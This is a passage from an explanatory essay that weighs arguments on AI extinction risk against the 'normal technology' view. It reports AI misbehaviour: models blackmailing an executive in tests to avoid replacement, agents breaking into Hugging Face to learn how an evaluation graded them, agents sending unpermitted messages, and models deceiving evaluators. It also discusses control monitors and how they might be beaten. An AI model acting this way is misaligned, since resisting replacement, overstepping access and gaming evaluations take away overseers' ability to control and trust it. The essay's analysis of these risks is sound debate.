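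Many people find this too pessimistic because training works most of the time. Chatbots usually do what users ask, and employers trust new staff without inspecting their brains. Berlinski's friend, who trusted engineers to build guardrails that work, made a version of this objection. The reply is that employers are protected by the police, by other employees and by new staff being about as capable as everyone else. None of these would do much to restrain a superintelligence. Good behaviour in a test is also weak evidence if the system can tell it is being tested, and TVW mentions reports of models trying to deceive their evaluators.

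The reply is convincing about verification, but it doesn't show that the goals are bad. Yudkowsky and Soares also have to claim that so few possible goals are compatible with human survival that training will almost certainly fail to produce one. This claim is much bolder than the premise in the list, and nobody has tested it on a system capable enough to settle the matter. People who think more goals are compatible with survival can accept everything above about sucralose and still expect training to succeed more often than not.

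### A reason to avoid shutdown

Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. The robot has a reason to resist being switched off, even if it doesn't fear death, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off.

A simple count shows why the point applies to goals other than making coffee. Imagine a system that can bring about any one of ten outcomes if it stays on, but only an eleventh, in which it does nothing, if it is shut down. If its goal is equally likely to be any of the eleven outcomes, there is a ten in eleven chance that it must stay on to achieve it. Money and computing power make more outcomes reachable, so by the same reasoning, acquiring them would help with most goals. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general version of this result in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), for idealised agents that always choose the best action for their goal.

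Developers, however, don't choose an AI system's goals at random. They train systems to follow instructions, including instructions to stop, and they might well succeed. The argument also assumes that the system plans ahead. A program that answers one question and then ends has little reason to avoid being shut down. LeCun denies that intelligence brings any desire for power.

The best reply is that customers pay for agents that finish long jobs despite obstacles, so companies train agents to do that. A person about to switch off such an agent is another obstacle to its task. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award and chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, worries most about this shift from systems that answer questions to systems that act.

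Some evidence now supports the argument as well. In June 2025 Anthropic published tests in which models worked as email assistants at fictional companies, and some of them blackmailed an executive who was about to replace them. The testers had designed the scenario to make blackmail an obvious way to avoid being replaced, so the result is a poor guide to how often models would do this in ordinary use. It does show that a model can resort to blackmail without anyone asking it to protect itself. The agents that broke into Hugging Face a year later also took access that nobody had given them.

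So the premise is credible for agents with long tasks. But "most goals" means most possible goals, and the danger depends on which goals training produces.

### Failures without a second attempt

Engineers usually make a new technology safe by letting it fail and then fixing it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this won't work for superintelligence, because a system able to defeat its makers would leave nobody to fix it. Tests on weaker systems may help, but people would eventually have to rely on safeguards that had never been tested against a system able to overcome them.

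Critics doubt that even a very capable system could kill everybody. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates the collapse of civilisation from extinction. People live all over the world, and some depend on modern infrastructure far less than others, so an AI that wrecked the world's institutions would still need another way to kill the survivors. The most common suggestion is an engineered virus. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project imagines an AI tricking a human into making and releasing one, and Soares imagines an AI synthesising new life forms in an automated laboratory. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, compares the task to assembling Lego without instructions. The order of the steps, the temperature and the surroundings all have to be right, and he thinks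 such a project would be more likely to fail than succeed. He says that if it were easy, designing drugs would be easy too.

One argument is that people can expect to lose to a superintelligence without knowing how it would beat them. An amateur who plays a chess grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's moves, but he can predict that he will lose. He can do so because grandmasters have beaten many amateurs. There is no such record for superintelligence, so the comparison supports the argument only for those who already think that superior intelligence usually wins.

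The better answer is that a failure can be permanent without killing anyone. If AI systems ran the power grids, the banks and the armies, and people could no longer replace or overrule them, humanity might survive for centuries without regaining control. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes the researcher Paul Christiano, who now sees "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. Xing's objection is a good one against the virus scenario, but it does not apply to a permanent loss of control.

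### Acting before proof

If people might not recover from the first serious AI failure, they have to work out what precautions they need before it happens. Bengio told Canada's House of Commons in March 2026 that nobody should deploy models that could evade human control, and that such models were on the horizon. He has also said that AI may not give the world decades to respond, as climate change did. The time could be shorter because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, decades of progress could happen in years if each advance in automated research makes the next one easier.

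Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that people must be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim, or it starts to resemble a religious argument. This is a fair objection to predictions of human extinction, which nobody could confirm afterward. But researchers can test several other parts of the argument, including whether models resist shutdown, whether they behave differently when they detect a test, and how much AI research they can do. People who make the argument should be able to say which results would change their minds, and some of its best-known advocates are much clearer about what would confirm their fears than about what would allay them.

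Another weakness is that the argument does not establish how much caution to take. Its conclusion is compatible with both Amodei's resident inspectors and a worldwide ban. To choose between them, people need some idea of how likely a catastrophe is and what they would give up by taking the precaution, and the premises do not include either.

### Misuse and "easy nukes"

The argument about misuse is different. Bostrom gave the best-known version in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, where he imagines that the laws of nature let anyone cause a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

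In Bostrom's thought experiment, Szilard discovers how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and batteries, and wants to keep it secret. He can't persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the secret. The American government might close every physics department, but the students would wonder why, and some would work it out. It could try to ban glass, metal and batteries, but people would hide them. Extortionists, nihilists and a few people who just wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities. Bostrom concludes that humanity was lucky that a real bomb takes several kilograms of fissile material.

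The risk grows with the number of people who can use the technology. If one person in a million would destroy a city given the means, there is probably no such person among a few dozen people who have the means, but there are about a hundred among 100 million. Bostrom calls these people the "apocalyptic residual". In his terms, a technology creates a "Type-1 vulnerability" if it is so destructive and so easy to use that their actions make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, given that states can neither watch everybody nor reliably act together. He defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output for over a decade.

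The more destructive a weapon is, the harder it must be to build for civilisation to survive. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, civilisation would probably survive. If the same five could spend the year making a germ that would kill billions, one successful group would be enough to devastate it. Bostrom mentions al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, as groups that sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them.

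In this argument, the danger is that AI could supply skill people lack. A model that could guide a novice through an expert's work would enable more people to do great harm. This argument does not need the second and third premises of the loss-of-control argument, since the harm can come from a model that does exactly what its user wants. In fact, obedience makes the model more useful to a murderer. The argument is also stronger because, as Joy had already noted, copying software takes no rare material, unlike building a bomb.

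The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the world is moving in this direction. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* he complains that people keep warning that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs and computers, but that he has not seen anyone produce a data series showing this trend. He also cites the lawyers' saying that "bad cases make bad law", meaning that rules written for extreme cases tend to work badly in ordinary ones. A defender of Bostrom can answer that no trend would lead up to the first easy weapon of mass destruction. That is true, but it means that no amount of reassuring history could count against the hypothesis. Experiments on whether AI helps novices do dangerous laboratory work would be better evidence than Hanson or Bostrom offers. Xing's doubts about making viruses matter more here than they did for loss of control, because an attacker needs a weapon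 that works.

Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that no such technology is waiting to be discovered. He argues that a general defence against easy weapons of mass destruction would need real-time surveillance of everyone in the world, perhaps in place before the weapon is invented. Readers who share LeCun's fear of centralised control may well find such surveillance as frightening as the weapon.

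### The estimates behind p(doom)

Both arguments depend on how likely a catastrophe is, and the most widely quoted expert estimates come from AI Impacts. For its newest survey, published in September 2026, it emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% responded, and the analysis uses 1,580 of the responses. In one question, it asked for the probability that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Portfolio reports that the median answer was 10%, twice the figure for 2023, and the mean was 18.3%.

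Scher described this result to TVW as something like a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all". The other half of the question covers humans losing control, so a researcher who expects people to live comfortably under machines they can't overrule would also give a high number.

The median also does not show how widely researchers disagree. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered the question in the 2023 survey gave a median of 5%, but the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%. Kauk also put the question to 241 AI models, whose answers were much closer together, at about 10%. Nearly a fifth of the models' explanations mentioned experts, surveys or forecasters, so the models may largely have been repeating what people had already published.

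Critics suspect that worried researchers are more likely to answer. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the 2023 survey might lean towards alarm. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report taking considerable steps to reduce and measure such bias, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* says misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method. Selection may also work the other way, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. The leading companies now publish less in the places where AI Impacts finds its respondents, so their staff are probably underrepresented.

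The wording of the question may matter more than who answers it. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), reports that in 2023 the institute asked for the odds of human extinction by 2100 in two ways. People who gave a percentage had a median of 5%. When people were asked for a "1 in X" chance and shown the odds of some familiar rare events, such as a lightning strike, the median was 750,000 times lower, or about one in 15 million. The question covered extinction from any cause, so the same adjustment can't simply be applied to estimates of AI risk. But few people have a good sense of the difference between one in a hundred and one in a million, and people asked for a percentage tend to answer in whole numbers.

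Individuals' estimates vary just as much, and they often cover different periods or assume different conditions, so averaging them would be meaningless. Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable, but added that nobody knows how to estimate it. Hubinger put the chance above 10% over the same period. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites an estimate of about 50%, with no date, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also cites a reported estimate of 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, if nobody regulates AI or slows it down.

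Headlines can also group very different catastrophes together. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic by 2030 if nothing changed. Their definition of catastrophe included a loss of $100 billion, which one severe hurricane can cause.

Not all researchers who take the risk seriously want to slow AI development. In the AI Impacts survey, 34% of respondents said they would be most optimistic if AI advanced faster over the next five years, and 34% said slower. More respondents were seriously worried about AI spreading false information (83%) than about a powerful AI with the wrong goals (46%).

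### Could the bomb have set fire to the air?

To show how reckless a 10% risk would be, people often compare it with a calculation from the Manhattan Project. At a meeting of about eight physicists in Berkeley in the summer of 1942, Edward Teller asked what an atomic bomb would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy made the next layer of air hot enough to do the same, the reaction might spread around the planet. Oppenheimer was alarmed and took a train to tell his superior, Arthur Compton.

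Hans Bethe, who later headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, worked through whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere and found it "incredibly unlikely". He told the story in a 1991 interview, which Horgan prints in full in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Emil Konopinski then did a more careful calculation, and Bethe considered the question closed well before the first test, in July 1945. At the test site, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would ignite.

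The document that people usually cite, report LA-602 by Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin, dates from the year after the test. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain how it works. At each temperature the authors compared how fast fusion would produce energy with how fast the hot air would lose it as radiation. They called the ratio the safety factor:

safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy production

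A fire can sustain itself only if the factor falls below 1. The factor came closer to 1 at high temperatures but never reached it. Nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the calculation used an estimate based on the size of the nuclei. Experiments at Oak Ridge in the 1950s found that fusion was less likely than estimated, so the real margin was wider.

The famous threshold of three in a million comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in *The American Weekly* in 1959 after interviewing Compton, not from the calculation itself. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* credits her article with bringing the story to the public. According to Nautilus, Buck wrote that Compton would go ahead only if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million. Horgan gives her figure as slightly less than one in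 three million, which is nine times smaller. The threshold therefore rests on Buck's account of a conversation 14 years after the event. Bethe, a colleague of Compton's who had done the physics, later wrote that she had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had been no chance at all of destroying the world.

Campaigners still use the comparison. In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, urged AI companies to calculate their chance of losing control of a superintelligence, as Compton had supposedly done for the bomb. The latest AI Impacts median of 10% is about 33,000 times the threshold of three in a million, and the 2023 median of 5% is about 17,000 times the threshold. With Horgan's version of the threshold, the ratios are 300,000 and 150,000.

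But these ratios compare different kinds of things. The physicists could settle their question by comparing two rates, each derived from known physics and a few assumptions that others could check. Anyone who doubted the answer could have found the mistake or measured the missing quantity, as the experimenters at Oak Ridge did. There is no such theory for AI. The 10% is the middle of a wide range of opinions, and respondents have no way of showing each other where they went wrong. If AI Impacts had asked for the risk as "1 in X" and got the answer that people gave about extinction in general, the estimate for AI would have been about 45 times below Compton's threshold. Even if Compton did set that threshold, it was his judgement about how much risk to accept, which can't be derived from physics.

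Physical calculations can also be wrong. In 1954 American scientists predicted that a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo would yield about 6 megatons, and at most 8. It yielded 15, because one form of lithium in the bomb added to the explosion when they had assumed it would not. The fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom thinks it was lucky that the mistake was in this calculation and not in the earlier one about the atmosphere.

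Tegmark's comparison makes more sense as a demand that developers assess the risk before going ahead. The scientists of 1942 took a remote danger seriously enough to work out an answer before the bomb was tested. AI developers are going ahead without such an answer. They can fairly reply that nobody knows how to do the calculation, but that is a weak reason to hurry.

### Should policy use these numbers?

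Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore estimates of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), they describe three ways to support a probability. An insurer can count past cases, but nobody has a record of other species that built superintelligence. An astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from a physical model, much as Bethe used physics to assess whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, but nobody has such a model of AI. That leaves personal judgement, and putting a number on it makes it look more exact than it is.

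They don't think good forecasters can fill the gap. Superforecasters earn their reputation on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and mostly on events that are not very rare. If somebody says 1% when the truth is one in a million, it would take a very long run of such questions to reveal the error. Professional forecasters and AI specialists also disagree. Kauk notes that they differed by roughly a factor of ten in a 2022 tournament on existential risk.

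Narayanan and Kapoor's other reason is political. A government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and they can't examine a forecaster's hunch. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that do some good even if the risk turns out to be negligible.

The obvious reply is that governments cannot avoid estimating the risk. A minister who lets development continue is assuming that the risk is small enough to accept. A pause is justified only if the risk is substantial, so a rule that allows only policies worth having even at negligible risk excludes a pause in advance, and the lack of a reliable estimate does not justify treating the risk as zero.

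This reply seems right, but the surveys are still a bad basis for calculation. They are decent evidence that many researchers take the possibility of disaster seriously, but a minister who can't tell whether the risk is 10% or one in 10,000 can't find the correct policy by multiplying that risk by eight billion lives. She can still ask how much harm each policy would do if its supporters were wrong, and whether a later government could reverse it.

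## What is the argument that AI is benign or an ordinary technology?

People who reject the case for exceptional caution usually make one or more of three claims. The first is that AI has no drive to dominate, so engineers can make it safe as they have other machines. The second is that AI will change the world about as slowly as electricity did, which leaves people time to adapt. The third is that predictions of doom are unscientific and harmful.

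Speakers often treat these claims as one, but a person can hold one without the others. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, has argued that machines may already have something like general intelligence. Yet in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, he told Mounk that he puts the risk of extinction by AI in the same category as the risk of aliens landing tomorrow. Narayanan, who helped develop the normal-technology view, expects the big changes to take decades. But in another interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he called threats to humanity's existence a valid worry and said he was glad that people were researching them.

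### No drive to dominate

In 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Scientific American* that intelligence does not produce a wish to rule. Humans have both because they descend from social animals that competed for rank. Software has no such ancestry, so LeCun and Zador concluded that it would not want power unless somebody built the desire in.

The introduction to Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes his complaint that stories of AI disaster project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He thinks despots and serial killers are products of natural selection in one species of primate.

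This is a good answer to films in which robots rebel out of resentment, but a poor one to Russell's coffee robot, which resists being switched off without resenting anybody. Singal points out in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that people who fear AI have long argued that it could kill without malice. Their usual example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary system whose only goal is to make paperclips and which keeps making them until it has used up everything, including people. The magazine Skeptic quotes a similar scenario in which an AI covers the Earth with solar panels and reactors, and people die because they have nowhere left to live.

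Yudkowsky and Soares decline to argue about whether Stockfish, a chess program, really "wants" to win. The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* replies that the question matters for prediction, because only something with real intentions can have bad ones, and that much of the case for doom makes sense only if machines become conscious. But people who play Stockfish can predict that it will defend its king even if they haven't decided whether it wants anything. Similarly, a program that reliably finds ways around obstacles is a problem for people in its way, whether or not it is conscious.

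LeCun and Pinker are probably right that AI will not inherit human ambitions. This removes one reason to fear it, but does not affect the argument about shutdown and resources.

### Safety by ordinary engineering

In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, resigned and wrote that people urgently needed to work out how to control systems much smarter than themselves. LeCun replied on X that this was as if someone in 1925 had urgently demanded a way to control aircraft that carry hundreds of passengers across oceans at close to the speed of sound. Nobody could have made a jet airliner safe before the turbojet existed, and engineers later did so through decades of careful work and small improvements.

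In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, compared worrying about evil machines to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Mars may one day be crowded, he argued, but nobody has landed there, so there is nothing useful to do about it yet.

Andreessen went further in *Why AI Will Save the World*, his 2023 essay for a16z. He described AI as code that people build, own and control, and called it superstition to think that AI might develop a mind of its own and decide to kill us. He expected AI to give every child a tutor and every scientist an assistant.

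LeCun's comparison with aviation is the most useful of the three because it includes a method. Aviation became safe because engineers studied crashes and changed the designs. But no crash threatened humanity's survival, and investigators could usually recover the wreckage. Regulators also helped, since a manufacturer can't sell a new airliner until they have certified it. Even Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, which treats robot takeover as a science fiction trope, lists aviation among the technologies that needed independent experts to monitor, test and approve them. The comparison therefore supports a position closer to Amodei's, which includes outside evaluators, than to Andreessen's.

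Hanania (2026), in *What if We’re Already “Solving” Alignment?*, offers a newer version of the engineering argument. He thinks most of the alarming AI incidents happened with the usual protections off. In his view, concluding from them that AI is inherently unsafe is like judging cars by crash tests run without seatbelts, airbags or automatic brakes. He adds that new technologies tend to show their dangers early, as cars, railways and aeroplanes did when they killed people almost as soon as anyone used them.

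The crash-test comparison fits Anthropic's blackmail experiment, where the company and the executive were fictional. It fits the attack on Hugging Face badly, because that test itself did harm outside the laboratory. The point about early warning also holds only if the dangerous version of a technology resembles the first version, which people who fear superintelligence deny.

The same disagreement came up in a debate in October 2023, when the machine-learning researcher Quintin Pope claimed that alignment had been "basically solved" because training already made models behave well. According to Shapira, in *AI Alignment Is Solved?!*, Pope's opponent replied that an observer surveying the Earth a million years ago would have seen fish swimming and beavers building dams, and could have concluded that no species would ever reach the moon. The comparison is a fair warning about extrapolation,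 but it gives no reason to think that training will fail.

### Which assumptions the last two years have tested

Ng assumed that dangerous AI was far off, and his assumption has held up worst. No AI system could have broken into a company in 2015, but hundreds of OpenAI's agents did so in July 2026. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) lists further cases that came to light afterwards, including an attack on a software repository and agents that used an old wiki to pass messages they had no permission to send. None of these incidents involved superintelligence, but they make research on controlling AI look timely, and Ng's joke depended on such research being premature.

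Andreessen's assumption that people control AI because they own it also failed, at least for some days in July. OpenAI owned the agents but, as Singal notes, had to learn from Hugging Face what they had done.

The break-in doesn't refute LeCun's claim about drives. The agents broke in to find out how the evaluation was grading them, which doesn't require a desire to rule anyone. But the evidence fits his opponents' argument equally well, since that argument doesn't depend on such a desire either.

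In the same 2024 exchange, LeCun said that researchers needed at least a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat before they worried about controlling superintelligence. Cats may still be smarter than AI systems by his standard, which gives a lot of weight to understanding the physical world. But the agents did not need that understanding to attack a company over the internet.

LeCun's central claim, that engineers can fix the failures as they come, is still an open question. In late September, Nvidia, whose chips run most advanced AI, announced a product that suggests what the fixes might look like. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* (Hong, 2026) describes its two parts. OpenShell runs each agent in an isolated environment with limited access to files, tools, networks and passwords. Sentry monitors the agent from outside, on separate processors, and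 is meant to stop it within milliseconds if it tries to cross the boundary. An Nvidia executive told reporters that the system could have stopped the Hugging Face breach if OpenAI had been using it. The executive had a commercial interest in saying so, and OpenAI's agents were already supposed to be isolated. But an outside monitor is the kind of fix LeCun would expect, and other people can test whether it works.

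### What "normal" means

The view that AI is a normal technology is a claim about how its effects arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor, who hold this view, do not think AI is harmless or minor. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say explicitly that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable, and Narayanan has compared AI's likely effects to those of electricity and the industrial revolutions.

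"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes three things people tend to call "AI progress". A method is an invention, such as a better way to train a language model. An application is a product that uses the method, such as software that writes up a doctor's notes. Adoption is what happens when hospitals buy the software, retrain their staff and change how they work. These move at different speeds, and adoption is usually the slowest, especially where mistakes are dangerous. A new model may take months to build, but a hospital that uses it to choose treatments will also need evidence, insurance and someone accountable for mistakes.

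Electricity is the favourite precedent of those who see AI as an ordinary technology. For decades after the first power stations opened, factories gained little from electric motors, because owners put one large motor where the steam engine had been. Output rose once they rebuilt their factories around many small motors, which took about 40 years. Similarly, an AI model's high score on a law exam is evidence of what the technology can do, but little evidence of how soon it will change lawyers' work, which involves much more than answering exam questions. Mounk recalls that in 2017 a man who is now famous in Silicon Valley pointed at a green field and predicted that robots would be building skyscrapers there in eighteen months. That did not happen, and California was still short of housing in 2026.

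If this is right, no single advance will suddenly transform the world, and societies can correct mistakes as AI spreads. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay presents this as the median outcome, without giving it a probability. It also makes predictions that should show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology, which is more than most participants in the debate have offered. Early evidence is mixed. In August 2026 the pair reported, from two case studies, that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research, which would be a serious obstacle to rapid self-improvement. But two case studies are limited evidence, and models are improving so quickly that the finding could change.

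The argument's weak point is that slow adoption holds back useful AI much more than it holds back harmful AI. A hospital has to convince its regulator before it uses a new system, but a thief doesn't. The agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't have to either, and they were still in testing. Narayanan told Mounk that bottlenecks delay both the good and the bad effects. His case is strong for jobs and growth, but we can't infer much from his history of factories about a system that can do damage before anyone has adopted it.

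In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, written in May 2026 in reply to a critic named Thompson, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that many people accept their economic views but reject their views on safety. They answer that the two sets of views rest on different arguments. One such reader, oliviahelens, writes in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But she objects that AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology, which would make "normal" a strange word for it.

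Calling AI an ordinary technology also causes problems for supporters of that view, because it sounds like a case against regulation. A legal scholar's review in Jotwell stresses that the argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation.

### Control without equal intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety depends on power, meaning the ability to change the world. Intelligence helps to get power, they say, but is not the same thing, and people decide how much power to give a machine. Many people assume that nobody could control a machine much cleverer than its makers. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea behind this assumption, that intelligence is a single scale with superintelligence at the top, and they call superintelligence as people usually conceive it "incoherent".

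Banks already supervise traders who may be cleverer than their managers by limiting what each trader can risk, requiring a second signature on large payments and having somebody else keep the records. Engineers can put similar controls on software without requiring the person in charge to understand how the program works. They can give it only the access its task requires, log what it does and build in a switch that cuts it off when something unusual happens.

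Banks also show how such controls fail. In 1995 the trader Nick Leeson was able to bring down Barings, one of Britain's oldest banks, because his managers in Singapore had let him run both the trading and the office that recorded the trades. People in finance knew the two jobs should be separate, but he was making what looked like large profits, and nobody wanted to interfere.

AI companies face the same temptation, because an agent with wide access gets more work done than one that keeps asking for permission. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that carelessness is also bad for business. They point to self-driving cars, where Waymo prospered by being cautious while Uber and Cruise gave up after serious accidents. This is a fair example of a market rewarding safety, but those accidents happened on public streets, in front of witnesses, and a state regulator could suspend permits. By contrast, the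 public knows about the July attack largely because the agents' victim noticed it.

The two sides have a factual disagreement about whether a capable enough system would find a way past any limit. Narayanan and Kapoor think that layers of ordinary protection will hold against any AI that people are likely to build, while Yudkowsky and Soares think that each layer will hold only until a system is clever enough to beat it. Both sides can explain why controls have worked on weaker systems.

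### Resilience or non-proliferation

A government that fears misuse can try to keep powerful AI in a few trusted hands, an approach called non-proliferation, a term from nuclear policy. Narayanan and Kapoor think it can't work for long. In the May 2026 essay, they call it "brittle" because it depends on a single chokepoint. If somebody steals a model's weights, or a company abroad trains a similar model, the protection is gone, and a society that relied on it has no other defense.

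They prefer resilience, which means spreading defences across society so that an attack does less damage wherever the attacker got his tools. A summary of the Knight First Amendment Institute essay lists four kinds:

- protection for democratic institutions and civil society
- the technical and policy skills that any effective defence requires
- measures that help however AI develops
- measures that make sense only if AI stays under human control.

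Phishing shows why Narayanan and Kapoor put the defences outside the model. The model gets the same request for a friendly email from a bank whether the user works there or wants to rob its customers. The recipient's email filter has a better chance of catching the fraud, since it can check who sent the message and where the link goes. In *At a glance*, they sum up an earlier essay by saying that making a model nobody can misuse is like making a computer nobody can use for bad things.

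Resilience is not enough against threats like Bostrom's easy nukes, where a single successful attack could be catastrophic. Stopping 99 attacks in 100 is good enough for phishing emails but not for engineered plagues. Persuasion's essay answers that an AI able to design a deadly virus could also design a vaccine, perhaps a universal one. It might, but the vaccine would still need trials, factories and people willing to take it. Slow adoption is central to the normal-technology argument, and it applies equally to defences. If hospitals and water companies take years to adopt new protections while criminals take weeks to adopt new weapons, the case for holding back the weapons gets stronger.

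The case for AI as a "normal" technology has moved somewhat towards this worry. In his slides on the Knight First Amendment Institute paper, Narayanan answers the question of whether the world is ready for catastrophic risks with "We have work to do but we're on track." The May 2026 essay is less comfortable. It warns that policymakers can either invest heavily in resilience or find themselves forced into extraordinary measures, such as non-proliferation, that would be more burdensome and less effective. Either way, governments have more to do than most readers would guess from the word "normal."

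Kapoor and Narayanan published their most recent statement on 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's. At more than 13,000 words, it is their longest discussion of safety since the original essay. They call the summer's events loss-of-control incidents and place themselves between the cybersecurity specialists and the AI safety researchers. They write that the safety researchers have largely seen a crisis of alignment that will get worse as agents learn to hide their reasoning. So the normal-technology view is now that loss of control has already happened and that people can manage it.

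The choice between the two policies also depends on which mistake would be worse. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI turns out to be a normal technology, drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse by concentrating AI in a few hands and leaving everyone else without defences. Their warning is fair, but it doesn't address the possibility that AI is not normal and resilience alone would not be enough.

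### "A 0% chance"

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told CBS in September 2026 that there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending in 2030. He called the warnings irresponsible and unscientific, according to Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*. Two days after that report, the podcaster Ezra Klein asked him about Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes societal collapse. Huang replied that the figure was not grounded in research and was not scientific just because it came from a scientist. Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, adds that Hinton had said much the same in August, calling estimates like his a "wild guess".

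Huang is right about Hinton's number, but his own estimate of zero is a much bolder claim. Taken literally, a probability of zero can't change in response to evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplies the old probability by a factor that reflects the new evidence, and zero multiplied by anything is still zero. Huang presumably meant that the risk is too small to bother with. That may be true for 2030, but it needs an argument, and he mainly told Klein that doomsayers have a horrible track record. They do, but nobody would be around to record a correct prediction of extinction, so the record could only ever show such predictions failing.

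He has called safety "paramount", wants companies to spend engineering effort on it, and told CBS that the industry should go "as fast as we can, but not faster than we should". Amodei could say the same, but the two disagree about how fast is too fast.

### Pinker on intelligence and goals

In September 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, challenged Steven Pinker to a public debate. Pinker refused, saying that debates reward put-downs more than truth, and replied in writing. *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026) calls most of the doom scenarios preposterous, starting with the paperclip maximiser.

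He first objects to the idea that intelligence is a quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine. He argues that an intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can't learn about the world by thinking alone, because that takes observation and experiment.

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander replies that he needs only the fact that each generation of models has been better than the last. GPT-3 could not reliably add one trophy to two, but GPT-4 could, and later models do far harder mathematics. He cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor accounts for about 80% of the variation in models' scores on tests as different as grammar and software engineering. He also recalls a 2017 parody that used Pinker's method to argue that no machine can be larger than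 a human, even though a cruise ship clearly is. The parody claimed that "size" is too confused an idea to extrapolate, because a snake is long but low and a bubble is wide but hollow.

Judging by what has happened since, Alexander wins this exchange. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that models could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would improve exponentially. Models soon solved such puzzles. The common factor in models' abilities is slightly less impressive than it sounds, because a company that spends more on a model tends to improve everything at once. It is still evidence against the claim that "smarter" has no meaning when applied to machines.

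But Pinker's point about experiment still holds despite the parody. A more intelligent system will need fewer experiments, but it can't learn some facts about cells or armies by reasoning alone. Better test scores also don't by themselves give a system power. Bostrom once illustrated the danger with gorillas, whose fate now depends on what humans do. Notes from the Circus' *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* fairly objects that this comparison skips a step. Anyone who uses it should explain what the machine could do and how that would give it power over people who resist.

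Pinker's best-known argument about goals is that the paperclip maximiser isn't intelligent. He argues that a system that pursued one goal and ignored all others, such as not killing people, would be "artificially stupid" (quoted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*), and that no technologically sophisticated society would build one and put it in charge.

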